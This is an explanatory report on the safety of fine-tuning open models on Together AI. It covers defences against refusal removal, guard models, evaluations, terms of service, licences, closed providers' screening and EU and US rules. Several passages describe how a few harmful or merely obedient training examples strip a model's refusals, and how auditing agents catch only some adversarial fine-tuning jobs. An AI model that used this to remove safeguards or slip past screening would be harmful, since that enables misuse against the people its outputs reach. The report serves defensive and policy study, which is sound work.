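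Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, penalizes changes along the internal directions associated with refusing. On Llama 3.1 8B, it kept attack success at 2% or less after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. After fine-tuning on harmless data, attack success was 3.5% to 5.5%, and the method lowered accuracy on the new task by about two percentage points. But in the harmful-data tests, 21% to 33% of the protected Llama's answers received a top or near-top rating for harm, even though it refused at least 98% of prompts. These results are hard to reconcile, so the low attack success rates deserve some caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

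Other methods have mixed records. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) compared two of them, Lisa and Vaccine, with ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7b-chat over seven tasks. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data during fine-tuning, while Vaccine makes the developer's original safety training more robust. When 30% of the data was harmful, attack success reached 49% with Lisa, 58% with Vaccine and more than 62% with LoRA alone. With harmless data, however, attack success was up to 39% with Lisa, against 25% with LoRA alone, so a customer with clean data could make their model less safe by using Lisa.

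A review of 24 recent protection methods found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that nobody else used, so it is very hard to say which method is best.

Together's customers can easily add refusal examples, which are ordinary lines in the training file. They could also write DPO pairs that mark a refusal as better than an unsafe answer. This is reasonable to try because, as Hossain and colleagues note, developers already use DPO in safety training. However, none of these studies measured whether it preserves refusals during a customer's fine-tuning job.

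The more elaborate methods don't fit Together's ordinary service, where customers can choose settings but can't rewrite the training procedure. Refusal-Teacher faces another obstacle because Together no longer offers text-continuation models for ordinary fine-tuning. A skilled customer could probably build something like Lisa on Together Post-Training, which accepts custom losses. RefusalGuard needs access to the model's internal activity during training, so the customer would probably have to download the weights and train on other machines.

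## Who is responsible for keeping a customized model safe?

The customer has most of the responsibility for keeping a customized model safe. Together's terms of service make customers answerable for what they put into the service and what comes out, and customers have to turn on the safety tools themselves. Together keeps the right to monitor and suspend customers, and some model licences add rules.

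### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It is useful after fine-tuning because the training job changes only the main model. If the hotel's Llama stops refusing to write phishing emails, a guard model can still flag the request as unsafe, and the hotel's software can withhold the answer.

Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced that customers could add Meta's Llama Guard to any of more than 100 open models by setting one parameter in each request, or query Llama Guard directly. Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025) announced a second guard model, made by Virtue AI and available through the same parameter. Together reported that VirtueGuard responds in 8 milliseconds and has a false positive rate of 5.8%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 58 of every 1,000 harmless emails to the hotel.

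Llama Guard and VirtueGuard Text Lite have since become harder to get through Together AI. According to the company's *Deprecations*, it removed five versions of Llama Guard from its pay-per-token service between March 2025 and August 2026. Customers can't start any of them on an on-demand dedicated endpoint either, though they can ask about a monthly reservation. Together AI's *VirtueGuard Text Lite* lists that model as unavailable on the pay-per-token service too. The company's catalogue still has a moderation section, so it may offer other guard models.

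The 2023 announcement describes guard models as optional, and neither announcement mentions customers' own fine-tuned models, so the hotel shouldn't assume anything is checking its endpoint. It could download Llama Guard 4 and run it separately, which would take about 24 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight.

### Evaluations and checks on training jobs

Together also sells evaluations, in which one model judges another's outputs. The judge can sort outputs into categories, score them on a scale or pick the better of two. The model being tested can run on the customer's dedicated endpoint, and the judge can come from Together or another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

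The hotel could use this to check whether its model still refuses harmful requests. It would upload a few hundred such requests, define the labels "refused" and "complied", and run the job on the tuned model, and also on the base model if the hotel can host it. Jobs with fewer than 1,000 examples usually finish within an hour. But the hotel has to think of the test, write or find the requests, and start the job.

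Since 8 June 2026, Together has automatically checked the format of training files. The Together AI changelog for November 2025 to November 2026 lists no screening of the examples' content and no safety test of the finished model. Together may have checks that it doesn't publicize, as Fraser and colleagues suspected of OpenAI.

Since August 2026, customers have also been able to download the exact tokens a job trained on, which would help a company work out why its model went wrong.

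### The terms of service

Together AI's terms of service, updated on 19 May 2026, make customers responsible for "all of Your Content and Output", meaning what they give the service and what it returns. The terms don't mention fine-tuned weights by name, but a training file would probably count as content.

These rules are older than the date at the top of the terms suggests. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that the May update added only two sentences, both about slow payments. ConductAtlas' *Together AI Terms of Service* also records that Together added a model licence link in October without changing the date.

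If the hotel's model gives a guest dangerous advice, the hotel can recover little from Together. Together provides the service "as is" and, with some exceptions such as gross negligence, limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It will defend customers against some intellectual property claims, up to $1 million, but not against claims that arise because the customer broke a model's licence.

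Together's customers may not use its service to communicate material that is libellous, obscene, harmful to minors or unlawful, or that encourages crime. A training file full of harmful examples would probably break these rules, but no rule forbids removing a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues undermined Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples that showed total obedience but contained nothing harmful. A customer who uploaded a file like that might not break any of Together's rules until the model produced something prohibited.

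The terms are stricter about data. Customers may not send Together "any financial or medical information of any nature", or sensitive personal data such as passport and credit card numbers. The hotel would have to remove all such information from its 5,000 emails. Read literally, the ban also covers XY.AI's insurance documents and probably Slingshot's clinical conversations. The terms allow separate agreements, and those companies presumably have them.

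Another clause prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Together probably wrote it with competitors in mind, but it could discourage outside researchers from measuring how fine-tuning on the platform affects safety.

Together says it may monitor customers' use to check that they follow the terms, but doesn't promise to. When a setting called zero data retention is on, Together doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them, which limits what it can review later. Together AI's *Zero data retention* and one version of its *Privacy and security* describe this setting as the default for new organizations. Another version of *Privacy and security* describes storage as the default, so customers should check their own settings.

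Together could still scan text as it passes through, and it may use de-identified logs to look for abuse. But if a guest complained a week later about something the hotel's model wrote, Together would have no copy of the conversation, so the hotel would need its own records.

Some developers of closed models make exceptions to zero retention for safety reasons. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company may keep and review data from certain models even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI may keep content from certain models and have people review it if its classifiers flag a possible violation.

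Together can suspend a customer if they break the terms or if the law requires it. It can also do so to prevent a credible risk of harm to itself or anyone else, even if the customer has broken no rule. It promises to take reasonable steps to give written notice first. Suspension doesn't affect weights the customer has already downloaded.

### Model licences

Customers also have to follow the base model's licence, which overrides Together's terms where the two conflict. Licences differ a lot in what they require.

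Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 includes an acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as developing weapons and practising medicine without a licence. The policy also requires companies to tell users about known dangers of their AI system, so if the hotel found in testing that its model no longer refused harmful requests, it might have to fix the model or warn its guests. Meta can end the licence of a company that breaks the rules, and the company must then delete the model. The policy still applies after the hotel downloads its fine-tuned version. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has a similar policy for its research models, and the policy explicitly covers "model derivatives".

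OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for. A company that passes on a modified version has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. A customer running a modified gpt-oss on Together still has to follow Together's rules, which don't conflict with the licence. Once the customer moves the model to its own machines, ordinary law is the main limit on how it can use the model.

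A use policy also does little unless somebody enforces it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers it examined had published use policies, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Meta would have particular difficulty enforcing its policy, since it can't see what people do with a Llama model on their own hardware.

### How closed providers screen fine-tuning

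OpenAI has checked fine-tuning jobs before and after training. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen training data with its moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4. Its later documentation describes testing the finished model in 13 categories of harm. If the model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks the customer from using it.

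Determined customers can evade such screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more thorough method, in which an AI agent examines the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then assigns a risk score. They ran more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack that basic content moderation had missed and five harmless fine-tuned models. With its best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

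Whether that is good enough depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a host runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. The agent would catch about six and also flag about ten innocent customers. The host could reasonably use those 16 flags to choose which jobs a person reviews, but it shouldn't block customers automatically.

The agent had trouble with harmless data that slightly weakens a model's safety, and such data is the hotel's most likely problem. An ordinary test of the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning would probably suit the hotel better.

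### Would checks by Together make a difference?

People who study open models disagree about how much controlling access to them can achieve. Few have written specifically about fine-tuning hosts, but the arguments about access apply fairly directly to them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that defences against misuse have to sit mainly outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, but an email provider can look for signs of phishing when the message arrives. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Together co-founder Percy Liang, pointed out that developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. They proposed judging open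 models by marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology.

By the same reasoning, a check by Together prevents little deliberate misuse if the customer can run the job elsewhere. That is easy with a small model like the hotel's Llama. A person with some technical skill could train an adapter for it at home on one good graphics card.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies that rent out computing power should take a larger role by keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. Few organizations own the hardware for the largest models, so a cloud company is in a good position to notice a dangerous project. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so almost nobody can run it at home. Training it takes even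 more memory, and engineers who know how to spread the work over many processors.

However, Heim's team focuses on very large training runs, which a cloud company can recognize from the amount of computing they use. A fine-tuning job can remove refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing, so a host would have to look at the data or the finished model. A customer Together turned away could also rent processors from another company, so checks on the largest models would work best if most hosts adopted them.

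Both arguments are mainly about people who want to cause harm, but Together's checks would probably help careless customers more. The hotel doesn't want to weaken its model's refusals, and it wouldn't change providers to avoid a safety test. Together already has everything it needs to run one. Qi and colleagues tested models with 330 harmful requests. At 500 tokens for each request and its answer, that is 165,000 tokens, less than 2% of the tokens in the hotel's training job. Together could run a similar test after every job and show customers how their model's refusals changed, even if it never blocked anyone.

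### EU and US policy

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, it uses a third of the Act's general thresholds, which are 10²³ operations for most models and 10²⁵ for the most powerful ones.

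The hotel is far below the limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a customer would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion more to reach the limit. The hotel's job processes 10 million, or one 500,000th of that. Even the largest dataset Together accepts, 100 gigabytes, holds about 25 billion tokens of text. Twenty passes through it, the most Together allows, would come to 500 billion tokens, about a tenth of the amount needed.

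A company that crossed the threshold would usually have to document only its own changes, including the new training data. If the original model were among the most powerful, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, the company would also have to assess and reduce the risks of its version.

The threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor guide to how much safety behaviour a model has lost. A customer can remove most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples and stay far below the threshold. The hotel may still have duties under other parts of the Act, such as telling guests that they are talking to an AI.

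Members of the US Congress from both parties have warned that Chinese AI models are a security risk. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China, with some exceptions. The ban would probably cover the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models that Together offers.
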